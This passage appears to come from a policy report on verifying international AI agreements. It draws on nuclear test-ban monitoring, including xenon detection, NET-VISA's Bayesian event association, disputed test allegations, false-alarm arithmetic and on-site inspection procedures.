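Waves show when and where something happened, and often whether it was an explosion. They cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way. Wotawa and Becker point out in *Atmospheric Transport Modeling and Data Fusion in Support of Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that only radioactivity in the air downwind can prove this. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive fragments that arise in no other way. Nuclear reactors also split these atoms, but the mixture of fragments can differ from a bomb's.

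Rock traps most of the particles from an underground explosion. To measure any that escape, a station draws air through a filter for a day, waits a day for short-lived natural radioactivity to fade, and measures the filter for another day. Xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks, but the wind may then take days or weeks to carry it to a station. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in October 2006. Half of the isotope xenon-133 decays every 5.2 days, so only about 16% of it is left after two weeks, and by then the wind has spread it thin.

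Xenon from an underground explosion may also never reach a monitoring station. If half of all underground explosions released too little xenon for any station to detect, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which would only halve the odds that a suspicious event was an explosion.

#### Tracing the air

*Atmospheric transport modeling* connects a xenon reading to an event on the map. A computer model uses weather data to calculate how much the air dilutes a release on its way to a station:

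expected concentration at a station = amount released × M

M is the dilution factor for a release at a particular place and time. If the seismic stations have already located an explosion, analysts can run the model forward from that spot to predict which stations should detect xenon, and when. They usually do not know how much gas escaped, but they can still check whether the relative readings at different stations fit the model. If M is three times as large for one station as for another, the first station's reading should be three times the second's, whatever the amount released.

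If nobody knows where the xenon came from, analysts run the model backward from the station to find the areas the air could have passed over. The data center does this every day for each radionuclide station, according to CTBTO's *Data Fusion and Atmospheric Transport Modelling (ATM)*. Software then lays the possible source area over a map of the events the wave sensors recorded. CTBTO can also ask ten weather centers around the world for their own calculations, and the centers aim to answer within 24 hours. For the 2006 test, the forward calculation closely matched the amount and timing of the xenon in Canada.

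An overlap on the map can be a coincidence, so it is stronger evidence when the area is smaller. About 14 events a day survive screening. Suppose that they are spread evenly over the Earth and that the xenon could have come from anywhere in 2% of the Earth's surface (roughly the size of Canada) during a particular week. On average, about two events would fall in that area and week by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 85%. A match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2. If readings from more stations narrowed the source to a single day and an area the size of Britain, the probability of a chance match would be only about 0.7%, and the ratio could be nearly 150.

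Weather models are imperfect, so a single calculation can put the plume in the wrong place. *Atmospheric Transport Modelling (ATM) in support of radionuclide monitoring* (Generoso, Achim and colleagues, 2025) describes how France's national data center, which used to rely on single runs, now starts a set of simulations automatically when seismic stations locate an event. Each simulation uses slightly different weather, and one version of the set has 31 simulations. The results give a range for each station's expected reading, so analysts can tell whether a mismatch is larger than errors in the weather data would explain. The researchers have also used Bayes' rule to work back from readings in Melbourne to a medical isotope plant whose actual emissions they knew, so they could compare the estimated release with the true one.

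Even with these tools, experts do much of the final weighing. The system does not routinely reduce all its evidence to one probability, although the physics is known. The CTBTO was still looking for new ways to combine wave and radionuclide data when it announced a workshop on the subject.

### Using Bayes' rule to sort the signals

Within the wave data, CTBTO has gone further. NET-VISA, a program that began as a research project in 2009, applies Bayes' rule to the association problem. The older software, called Global Association, uses rules of thumb to group arrivals and ignores stations that detected nothing. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains everything the stations did and did not record. In symbols, it searches for the x that maximizes

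P(x) × P(y | x)

where x is a complete set of events, with their times, places, depths and magnitudes, and y is all the arrivals at all the stations.

P(x) is the prior. In the version Arora and colleagues published, events occur 4.6 times an hour on average and become ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. The prior puts 99.9% of its weight on the pattern of past earthquakes and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over the Earth, so an explosion in a quiet region always has a probability above zero.

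P(y | x) is the probability that the stations would record the data y if the events x took place. For each station, the program estimates the chance of detecting a wave from an event of a given size, depth and distance. It also estimates how far measured times and directions usually differ from the predictions, and how often noise causes a false arrival. It learns these estimates from events that analysts have reviewed. To find a good explanation for the arrivals, the program proposes events that could have caused them, moves arrivals from one event to another, adjusts each event's place and size, and deletes any event that the data do not support.

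Silent stations lower the odds that a proposed event occurred, as silent insiders did in the warehouse example. Suppose five stations would each have an 80% chance of detecting the event and a 1% chance of recording a matching arrival through noise alone. Two stations record a matching arrival and three do not. Each arrival has a likelihood ratio of 80, so together they have a ratio of 6,400. Each silence has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2. The three silences lower the combined ratio to about 53.

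#### How much better it works

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older software, without listing more false ones, when tested on seven days of data it had not been trained on. It also found events in the United States that were in a national earthquake catalog but that CTBTO's analysts had missed.

The data center later ran the two programs side by side. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for the older software. About 53% of the events on NET-VISA's list did not appear in the bulletin, compared with 56% for the older list, so analysts still had many to delete.

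The bulletin is an imperfect standard for both comparisons. In the first test, the analysts had started from the older software's list, which probably favored that software. By 2018 they were also reviewing extra events from NET-VISA, which probably helped NET-VISA. The check against the American catalog is better evidence because that catalog did not depend on CTBTO's analysts.

A prior based on past earthquakes could make secret tests harder to detect, since a state might well choose a region with no past earthquakes. The prior had little effect on North Korea's 2013 test, which NET-VISA gave a total score of 821.5 after subtracting only 12.7 points for its unusual location. A faint explosion would score much lower, so the penalty for an unusual location could cause the system to miss it.

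In 2025, Working Group B approved NET-VISA's list to replace the older software's list as the starting point for the analysts' review. The approved version uses long-term priors, whereas earlier versions updated most of their seismic figures every week from the previous 60 days of data. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term* that the new priors come from about five to ten years of data and stay fixed for a year or longer, which should make the results more consistent. Fixed priors would also suit an AI agreement, because neither side could suspect the other of adjusting them after an alarm.

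### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

An AI verifier could borrow much of this procedure. Missing chips, unusual heat and an insider's tip would replace the arrivals, and a hidden site would replace the event. A model like NET-VISA's would predict how strongly a site of a given size should show up in each stream, and would lower the estimated probability that the site exists when an expected signal was absent. The verifier could screen out buildings whose power use drops every night, much as the test-ban system's data center screens out deep earthquakes. It could also use power readings to spot a possible problem at a declared site within minutes, then perhaps resolve it days later by re-running the recorded work.

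The calibration would be much harder to copy for AI verification, which would start without a comparable record of past events. *Using ISC Data to Build a Prior of Seismicity for NET-VISA* (2015) calls "empirically calibrated measures of the uncertainty" crucial to the program's performance. Earthquakes supply most of these measures, because their waves travel through the same rock as a bomb's. About 35,000 ordinary seismic events a year show how reliably each station detects waves and how large its timing errors are. States have also carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, which show how explosions differ from earthquakes. The treaty also commits its members to help calibrate the stations.

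Declared training runs could fill part of this gap, because an undeclared run would do similar work on similar chips. Suppose the two states declare 100 large runs, and analysts who see only the power readings recognize 90 of them. The detection rate for undisguised training would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 83% to 94%. Analysts could estimate the false-alarm rate in the same way, using readings from honest inference. Neither figure would measure how well the method works against a state that disguises its training.

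NET-VISA treats false arrivals as random noise unrelated to real events. That is reasonable for seismic stations, since nobody disguises earthquakes, but it would be a bad assumption for AI, because a state would tamper with its meters precisely when it had something to hide. A state would also have more control over the evidence. It can try to muffle a nuclear explosion but can't change how fast waves cross the Earth, whereas with AI it controls the software on its chips, the schedule of its jobs and the batteries between its servers and the power line.

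Much of the AI evidence would also come from the inspected party. Test-ban stations are on the territory of member states too, so CTBTO authenticates their data, and a seismic station reports whether the door of its equipment vault is open. Stations in other countries provide stronger protection, because many of them detect a large explosion and the testing state cannot interfere with them. But no instrument in another country records the same current as a power meter inside a data center.

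AI has no good equivalent of xenon either. A fresh mixture of fission products can show that a nuclear explosion took place, but heat, electricity use and missing chips all have innocent explanations. The closest thing to proof would be the forbidden model itself or a complete record of its training. Wind can carry xenon across a border, but a state can keep the model and the record on encrypted disks inside its own territory.

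NET-VISA's mathematics also depends on an explosion happening at one place and one moment. A training run lasts for months and can move between sites. A verifier would have to decide whether three weeks of odd power readings in one city and five weeks in another came from the same run, without a travel-time formula to link them.

Calibration would also go out of date faster, because data centers change with each generation of chips and training software. CTBTO has to replace aging equipment, and in 2025 it completed or advanced 62 such projects at certified stations, but the rock between the stations stays the same. Researchers measured the A100's energy use per operation in detail, but two generations of chips have already succeeded it, and a verifier would have to repeat such measurements for every important new chip.

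## False alarms, missed events and disputed cases

Good calibration does not prevent disputes. Since 1997, signals from the nuclear test-ban system have led to one well-known false alarm, one confirmation that came almost two months late, and two claims of secret tests that other experts dispute. An AI verifier should expect such cases more often, because it would have less calibration data and would monitor many more innocent sites.

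### The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. American intelligence had also noticed activity at the site that summer, which seemed to fit the seismic evidence. On August 28, the *Washington Times* reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia's atomic energy minister replied that the event was an ordinary earthquake under the Kara Sea, 60 miles from the islands, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997).

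Seismologists already had good evidence that the event was not at the test site. Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian monitoring organization NORSAR, reports that its analysts very quickly placed the event at least 100 kilometers away. Their best estimate had an error of about 10 kilometers in its least certain direction. Ringdal was not sure that this figure was accurate, but the error would have had to be ten times larger for the event to have been at the test site.

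The waves also looked like those from an earthquake. Earthquakes tend to produce strong *shear waves*, which move the ground from side to side, while explosions mostly produce *compressional waves*, which push and pull it. The Federation of American Scientists described a strong consensus among experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that the event was a small earthquake.

Officials took much longer to agree. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) reports that US spokesmen were still describing "explosive characteristics" at the end of August, and other officials called the event unresolved in late September. The CIA took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. Even then, it did not decide whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site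 Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

The activity at the test site could support the seismic signal only if both came from the same place. Likewise, someone verifying an AI agreement would be wrong to multiply the likelihood ratios for unusual heat in one city and a suspicious lease in another as if both concerned one hidden site.

### The late xenon of 2013

North Korea announced a nuclear test on February 12, 2013. Seismic stations located the explosion within hours, but no station found radioactive gas from it for weeks. In early April, 55 days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan recorded two forms of xenon, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. A Russian station at Ussuriysk recorded lower levels soon afterwards.

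The ratio of the two forms indicates the gas's age because xenon-131m has a half-life of about 12 days, more than twice that of xenon-133. After 55 days, less than 0.1% of the xenon-133 and about 4% of the xenon-131m would remain, changing the ratio by a factor of about 60. (A full calculation also includes xenon produced by decaying iodine.) The measured ratio fit a release of gas that was more than 50 days old, and wind models showed that the air could have come from the test site. Anders Ringbom and colleagues concluded in a 2014 paper that the xenon was likely related to the test. Workers may have released it by opening a tunnel.

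The xenon would have been much weaker evidence without the seismic record, because a reactor can also release old gas. Analysts could test the gas against the place and date of the explosion, which they knew from the seismic record.

An analyst who in March had treated the missing gas as strong evidence against a nuclear explosion would have been wrong. Stations never found any gas that analysts could link to North Korea's previous test, in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that the rock held back over 99.9% of the radioactive material. The late xenon is a reason for AI verifiers to keep old meter readings and hashes of work records. An engineer might report a forbidden run a year after it ended, and the verifier could then test the report only against records it had kept.

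### Radioactive traces without a tremor in 2010

In May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products. The air had passed over North Korea a few days before. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish expert on atmospheric radioactivity, argued in a 2012 paper that a small nuclear test around May 11 could explain the readings. He put the yield at roughly 50 to 200 tons of TNT. No seismic network had reported an explosion.

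David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards then searched recordings from a station in northeastern China for signals resembling those of known North Korean tests. They found none on the days De Geer's scenarios required and concluded that any explosion in solid contact with the surrounding rock must have been smaller than about one ton.

Both results could be correct if North Korea had muffled the explosion by *decoupling*, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the rock. For a 50-ton explosion to look smaller than one ton, the cavity would have had to weaken the signal by a factor of more than 50. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a US National Academy of Sciences report that put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. The highest on record is a factor of 70, in salt. North Korea's known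 tests were in hard rock, so De Geer's scenario requires more muffling than the report estimated.

Suppose the xenon was 20 times more probable with a test than without one, and a test of that size would have escaped the seismic search only 5% of the time. The combined likelihood ratio is about 20 × 0.05, or 1, which leaves the verifier's initial probability of a test unchanged. But if half of such tests would have escaped the search, the combined ratio is 10. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how well a cavity can hide an explosion, and more xenon data would not resolve that.

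In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny seismic event near the test site on May 12, 2010, and identified it as a nuclear test with a yield of about three tons. Kim, Richards and others compared its waves with those of known explosions and earthquakes, and judged in 2017 that it was more like an earthquake. Researchers had looked closely at that week because of the xenon. Small earthquakes are common, so a sensitive enough search will often find one near the expected date.

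### Xenon from medical isotope plants

Sources other than bomb tests also release radioactive xenon into the air. Hospitals use technetium-99m for millions of scans a year, and most of it comes from uranium that has spent several days in a reactor. Xenon escapes when a plant dissolves the uranium to extract the medical material. Because the uranium was in the reactor so briefly, the mixture of xenon isotopes can resemble the mixture from a bomb more closely than a power station's emissions do.

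Isotope plants can release enough xenon-133 for their emissions to be mistaken for those of an underground nuclear explosion. A one-kiloton explosion creates about 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133 (one becquerel is one decay per second). If the rock held back 99.9% of it, about 10¹³ becquerels would escape, which is about as much as some isotope plants have released in a single day.

Scientists reduce the problem partly by measuring normal background levels. They run extra xenon detectors for months in places such as northern Japan to learn how high the readings go when the wind comes from known plants. Several producers have pledged to try to keep their releases below 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day, 1/2,000 of the 10¹³ above. Some also put monitors in their chimneys and share the data voluntarily.

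The chimney data can make an ambiguous reading useful. Suppose a station measures 0.9 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic meter of air, and a plant upwind usually releases between 10¹¹ and 10¹³ becquerels a day. If the wind model gives a dilution factor of 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic meter, the plant could have added between 0.01 and 1 millibecquerel per cubic meter, so it might account for all of the reading or almost none of it. If the plant's chimney monitor recorded 9 × 10¹² becquerels that day, the plant accounts for the whole reading. If the monitor recorded 10¹¹, the plant accounts for only about 1%, and analysts need to look for another source.

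A government could have a plant on its own territory overstate its xenon releases to hide a nuclear test. Monitoring stations in other directions from the plant would help expose this, because they would measure less xenon than the false figure predicts. An AI verifier could similarly collect data on the normal heat and electricity use of smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other businesses that use power day and night, before it had to judge a suspicious building nearby.

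### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a decoupled nuclear test on June 22, 2020. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty, according to Liang. China called the accusation groundless. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, issued the same day as the accusation, Floyd (2026) said that the CTBTO's network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this.

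Eleven days later, another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. On the same day, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, but these events were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.

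Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a station can record a signal too faint to identify. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO first reported no sign of an explosion and only later mentioned the two events. A verifier that reports finding nothing should also report the smallest violation it could have found.

#### What independent analysts found

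NORSAR estimated that the signals corresponded to only 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same from a single station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It also could not locate the events exactly, whereas in 1997 the location had nearly settled the question.

Other kinds of evidence did not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible signs. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, found no sign of a test in public seismic data. Nobody has announced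 any radioactive traces, but a well-contained test might not leave any. These negative results would be likely with or without a small muffled test, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, calls the evidence inconclusive but takes the accusation more seriously. It multiplies a US estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are less powerful. This is close to circular, because the estimate rises above 10 tons only by assuming that China hid an explosion in a cavity.

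SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. If so, both signals should come from the same spot beneath the test site, where SWP places them. But Floyd published coordinates about 60 kilometers apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometers from the test site. The coordinates could be badly wrong because the signals were so weak. The collapse theory could then survive, but the location would not support the accusation either.

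#### More sensitive searches find more innocent events

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reprocessed the network's data for June 21 to 23 with a method that looks for signals shaped like those of earlier events nearby. The method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed one event in the region around Lop Nur for those three days, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's software found 30, including 12 on June 22. Two-thirds of them fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests most came from mines and other industry. Analysts have not yet reviewed them.

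This is useful for finding events the network missed, but a faint signal proves little by itself. If the region has around ten such events a day, a search for one on a particular day will nearly always succeed, whether or not there was a test. The signal is strong evidence only if its exact time and place match other information. Larger events are much easier to judge. When a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the test site in February 2022, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

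The public evidence therefore does little to settle whether the 2020 event was a nuclear test. The United States may have secret intelligence that points more clearly to a test, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did. The treaty's procedures for resolving such disputes cannot be used until it takes effect. The two governments have been discussing the matter privately, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on September 30, 2026, to improve its detection of small nuclear tests.

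### Innocent causes of AI alarms

A data center can look suspicious for many ordinary reasons. The table lists four common ones and the evidence that might clear them up.

| Innocent cause | What the verifier might notice | What could clear it up |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient code | Chip time that the declared work does not explain | Re-running a sample with the recorded settings |
| Hardware failure | Repeated work after a crash, or chips that stop reporting | Error logs and the broken parts |
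| Clerical error | A declaration that conflicts with meters and the chip registry | Delivery notes and work orders |
| Another industry | Heat and steady power use in an unregistered building | Sales records, deliveries and permits |

Hardware failures alone could cause many alarms. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It attributed more than three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta kept the chips training productively more than 90% of the time, but the hypothetical check at declared sites raises an alarm when more than 10% of chip time is unexplained. A slightly less reliable cluster could therefore trigger the alarm even if its operator was complying with the agreement.

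A clerical error can be larger. Many AI servers hold eight chips, so a clerk who enters the number of servers in the chip column understates the site's chip count by a factor of eight.

### Many sites produce many alarms

Suppose the verifier checks 200 declared sites every month, and an honest site has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each check. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

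200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24

Each site would have a false alarm about once in eight years, so its managers might think the system worked well. The verifier would receive one about every two weeks from all the sites combined, with an 87% chance of at least one in a given month. If there were also one real violation a year, and the check had an 80% chance of detecting it, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine.

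To limit false alarms to one a year, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% per check. Raising the alarm threshold that far would probably cause it to miss many violations. A second, more expensive check after each alarm is usually better. If the second check clears 90% of innocent sites and confirms 90% of real violations, false alarms fall from 24 to 2.4 a year, while the detection probability falls only from 80% to 72%. These numbers assume the second check does not repeat the first one's mistake, such as using a wrong utilization figure.

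### Requiring two streams to agree

In the earlier k-of-n example, three independent streams each had a 5% false-alarm rate, so at least one raised a false alarm about 14% of the time. Suppose each stream now detects 70% of violations instead of 50%. The table applies three rules to the 2,400 checks the verifier makes each year.

| Streams that must raise an alarm | False alarms a year | Violations missed |
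|---|---|---|
| At least one | 342 | 2.7% |
| At least two | 17 | 21.6% |
| All three | 0.3 | 65.7% |

Requiring two alarms instead of one prevents about 325 false alarms a year, but the verifier misses eight times as many violations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of error is. If there is one violation every ten years, the stricter rule adds about 0.019 missed violations a year. A missed violation would then have to be more than 17,000 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the looser rule. That could be true if every alarm led to a few emails and a violation threatened a country's security, but not if every alarm started a diplomatic crisis.

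A 90-day training run would overlap with about three monthly checks. If the results were independent from month to month, the two-alarm rule would miss the run in all three checks only about 1% of the time. But a state that found a good disguise would keep using it, so the true figure could stay close to the single-check miss rate of 21.6%.

In the same earlier example, a shared clerical error set off alarms in all three streams in 2% of honest cases. That error would raise the two-alarm rule's total from 17 false alarms a year to about 65.

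The verifier could ask for an explanation after a single alarm and reserve serious steps for cases where two streams agree. Under the assumptions above, this would still produce hundreds of questions a year, so most would have to be routine and easy to answer.

### Alarm fatigue and deliberate false alarms

People who hear many false alarms stop responding properly, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported in a 2013 review that between 72% and 99% of clinical alarms were false, and that hospital staff can become desensitized.

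Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive check less effective. In the earlier trial of compute accounting, the engineers detected 80% of diversions with a 5% false-alarm rate, and could detect 92% if they accepted a 20% rate. If the extra false alarms meant that analysts properly investigated only 60% of alarms, they would catch 0.92 × 0.60, or about 55%, of diversions, compared with 80% if they used the less sensitive check and investigated all its alarms. Supervisors could test for fatigue by occasionally adding a staged alarm and seeing whether anyone follows it up.

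A state could exploit the verifier's fatigue by deliberately causing harmless alarms. Each investigation would find an innocent explanation, and the verifier might face pressure to raise its thresholds or stop investigating. The state could then begin a real violation that looked like the earlier incidents. A rival state or an outside group might also create false alarms to damage trust in the agreement, for example by submitting false testimony.

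The verifier should therefore record how each false alarm began, and should not relax a check only because it has gone off often. It could also fully investigate some minor alarms chosen at random, so a state could never be sure that a familiar-looking one would be dismissed. Unusually high totals are also worth examining. A state with 100 of the 200 sites should average about 12 false alarms a year. If the alarms were independent and the 1% rate was correct, the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in a thousand. Deliberate provocation could produce such a total, but a batch of faulty meters could do so just as easily, so the verifier would have to test the meters first.

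## What should trigger an on-site inspection

Inspectors could settle some of the disputes that remote evidence leaves open, but every visit intrudes on a state that may have done nothing wrong. An agreement therefore needs a *trigger*, a condition that allows a closer check, up to an on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate one in the early 1960s for a ban on all nuclear tests, because seismologists often could not tell an underground test from an earthquake.

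### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. According to Time's *world test ban chronology*, the United States had suggested 20 in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had offered three.

American officials said the number of inspections should follow from science. In an Eisenhower-era paper that the nonprofit ICAAD has put online, they rejected any quota based on "a purely political decision". In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) explains that as a US negotiator he used a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists had claimed there were at most 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. If there were 100, as American scientists thought possible, the United States would want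 20.

American officials also disagreed about the number of events. William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 a year and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them (State Department, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted a figure of about 60 (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*, 1963). The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected about 150, in a memorandum that the State Department (1963) later published. One inspection for every five events could mean as few as 4 a year or as many as 30, depending on whose estimate was right.

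Bargaining also affected the number of inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. Better instruments justified part of the cut, but the Joint Chiefs said they had never approved fewer than 12.

Seven inspections would not have made detection likely anyway. McNamara had divided the chance of proving a violation into four probabilities, which are multiplied together: that instruments detect the test, that officials distinguish it from other events, that the inspected area includes the test site, and that inspectors find evidence there. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* calculates that chance as 1 in 100 with five inspections a year under fairly conservative assumptions, and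 3 in 100 with six under fairly liberal ones.

A hypothetical example shows how little the disputed difference between three and seven inspections affected the chance of exposing a test. Suppose that instruments detect 90% of tests, officials choose at random among 60 events, and each of the last two probabilities is 50%. Seven inspections would then expose a single test 2.6% of the time, and three would expose it 1.1% of the time. Officials would not have chosen at random, and a series of tests would have been more likely to be exposed than a single one, but neither three nor seven inspections would have made exposure close to certain. Daley concludes that each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it should accept.

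For the Soviet Union, more inspections also meant more foreigners who might be spies. Khrushchev called inspection unnecessary and said he had offered two or three only for the sake of an agreement. Dean thought such a small quota would be nearly useless. He argued that the United States would never dare to use its last inspection and would have a great debate before using any after the first, so a quota of three would in practice allow only one.

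In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even this offer and refused to allow any inspections, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The United States then prepared more underground tests, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

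### The test-ban treaty's procedure

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) lets any member request an on-site inspection, and a 51-member Executive Council votes on the request. The treaty sets no quota for inspections.

The evidence for an inspection request must come from the treaty's monitoring network, from technical information a state gathers through *national technical means* (its own tools for watching other states from outside, such as satellites), or from both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means because only a few rich states have good ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV*. The treaty's wording seems to exclude requests that rest only on a human source. If an AI agreement copied it, an engineer's report of a hidden site, however detailed, would not be enough to trigger an inspection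 without supporting technical evidence.

Members should first try to resolve a suspicion among themselves whenever possible, and a state that receives a question must answer within 48 hours. This step is optional, so a state that fears delay can request an inspection at once, and short deadlines then apply.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The organization's head passes the request to the accused state | 6 hours after the request |
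| The accused state gives its explanation | 72 hours after the organization's head asks for it |
| The Executive Council votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors reach the country | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension |

The American plan of 1963 was far slower. The State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18* gave the accusing side 60 days to submit its data, and further steps could take another 19. A 90-day training run would be nearly over after those 79 days.

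An inspection needs at least 30 Council votes in favor, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Once inspectors have filed their progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. Drilling or extending the inspection requires a majority in favor. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods that would work. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometers, twice the area in the 1963 plan. A state never has to accept two inspections at the same time.

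The treaty also discourages frivolous and abusive requests. The Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, and can suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

Nobody has used any of these procedures, because states can neither request nor carry out an inspection until the treaty takes effect (Earth Magazine, *On-site inspections*). In August 2026 the European Union was still urging the remaining states to ratify, and money problems threatened the monitoring network (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

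CTBTO has therefore practiced on invented cases. It held a full exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a larger one beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014. In the second, inspectors had to decide whether a fictional country called Maridia had tested a bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan* describes. The search took five weeks and 150 tons of equipment, according to Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

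John Walker, who led the evaluation, judged the 2014 exercise a success "on its own terms" and an improvement on 2008, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. His verdict was preliminary, and the team was working in a country that wanted it to succeed. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries joined a third exercise, in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Such exercises can test equipment and logistics, but not whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a powerful state.

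### Two procedures that states could use but rarely do

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but it can then keep them outside the suspected site for several days while the two sides negotiate access.

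No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is partly because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a state that hid its weapons well looks innocent. A request can also expose the intelligence behind it and invite a retaliatory request. States have had quieter options, such as asking each other for clarification, and in Syria they relied on special missions and a Security Council resolution. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred violations, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it did. Each year without a request probably makes the first one a bigger political event.

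The IAEA can request a *special inspection* when the information a state provides, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. It carried one out in Romania in 1992, but the new Romanian government had invited it to examine secret work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites in North Korea after its plutonium measurements did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused and within weeks announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

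The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not request a special inspection in Syria, the best-known later case. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria let inspectors see the site once, in 2008, before refusing further visits. Some experts called for a special inspection, but others expected Syria to refuse, which would have created another crisis without producing evidence. In 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations without a special inspection.

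The refusal of the Korean request still helped bring the case before the Security Council within about two months. But the agency gets far more use from *complementary access*, a short-notice visit allowed in states that have accepted its wider access rules. It typically makes more than a hundred of these visits a year, and most are routine, so a visit doesn't amount to an accusation. An AI agreement would probably lead to more inspections if it gave the verifier a modest right to use every month rather than a sweeping one to save for an emergency.

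### How likely a violation has to be

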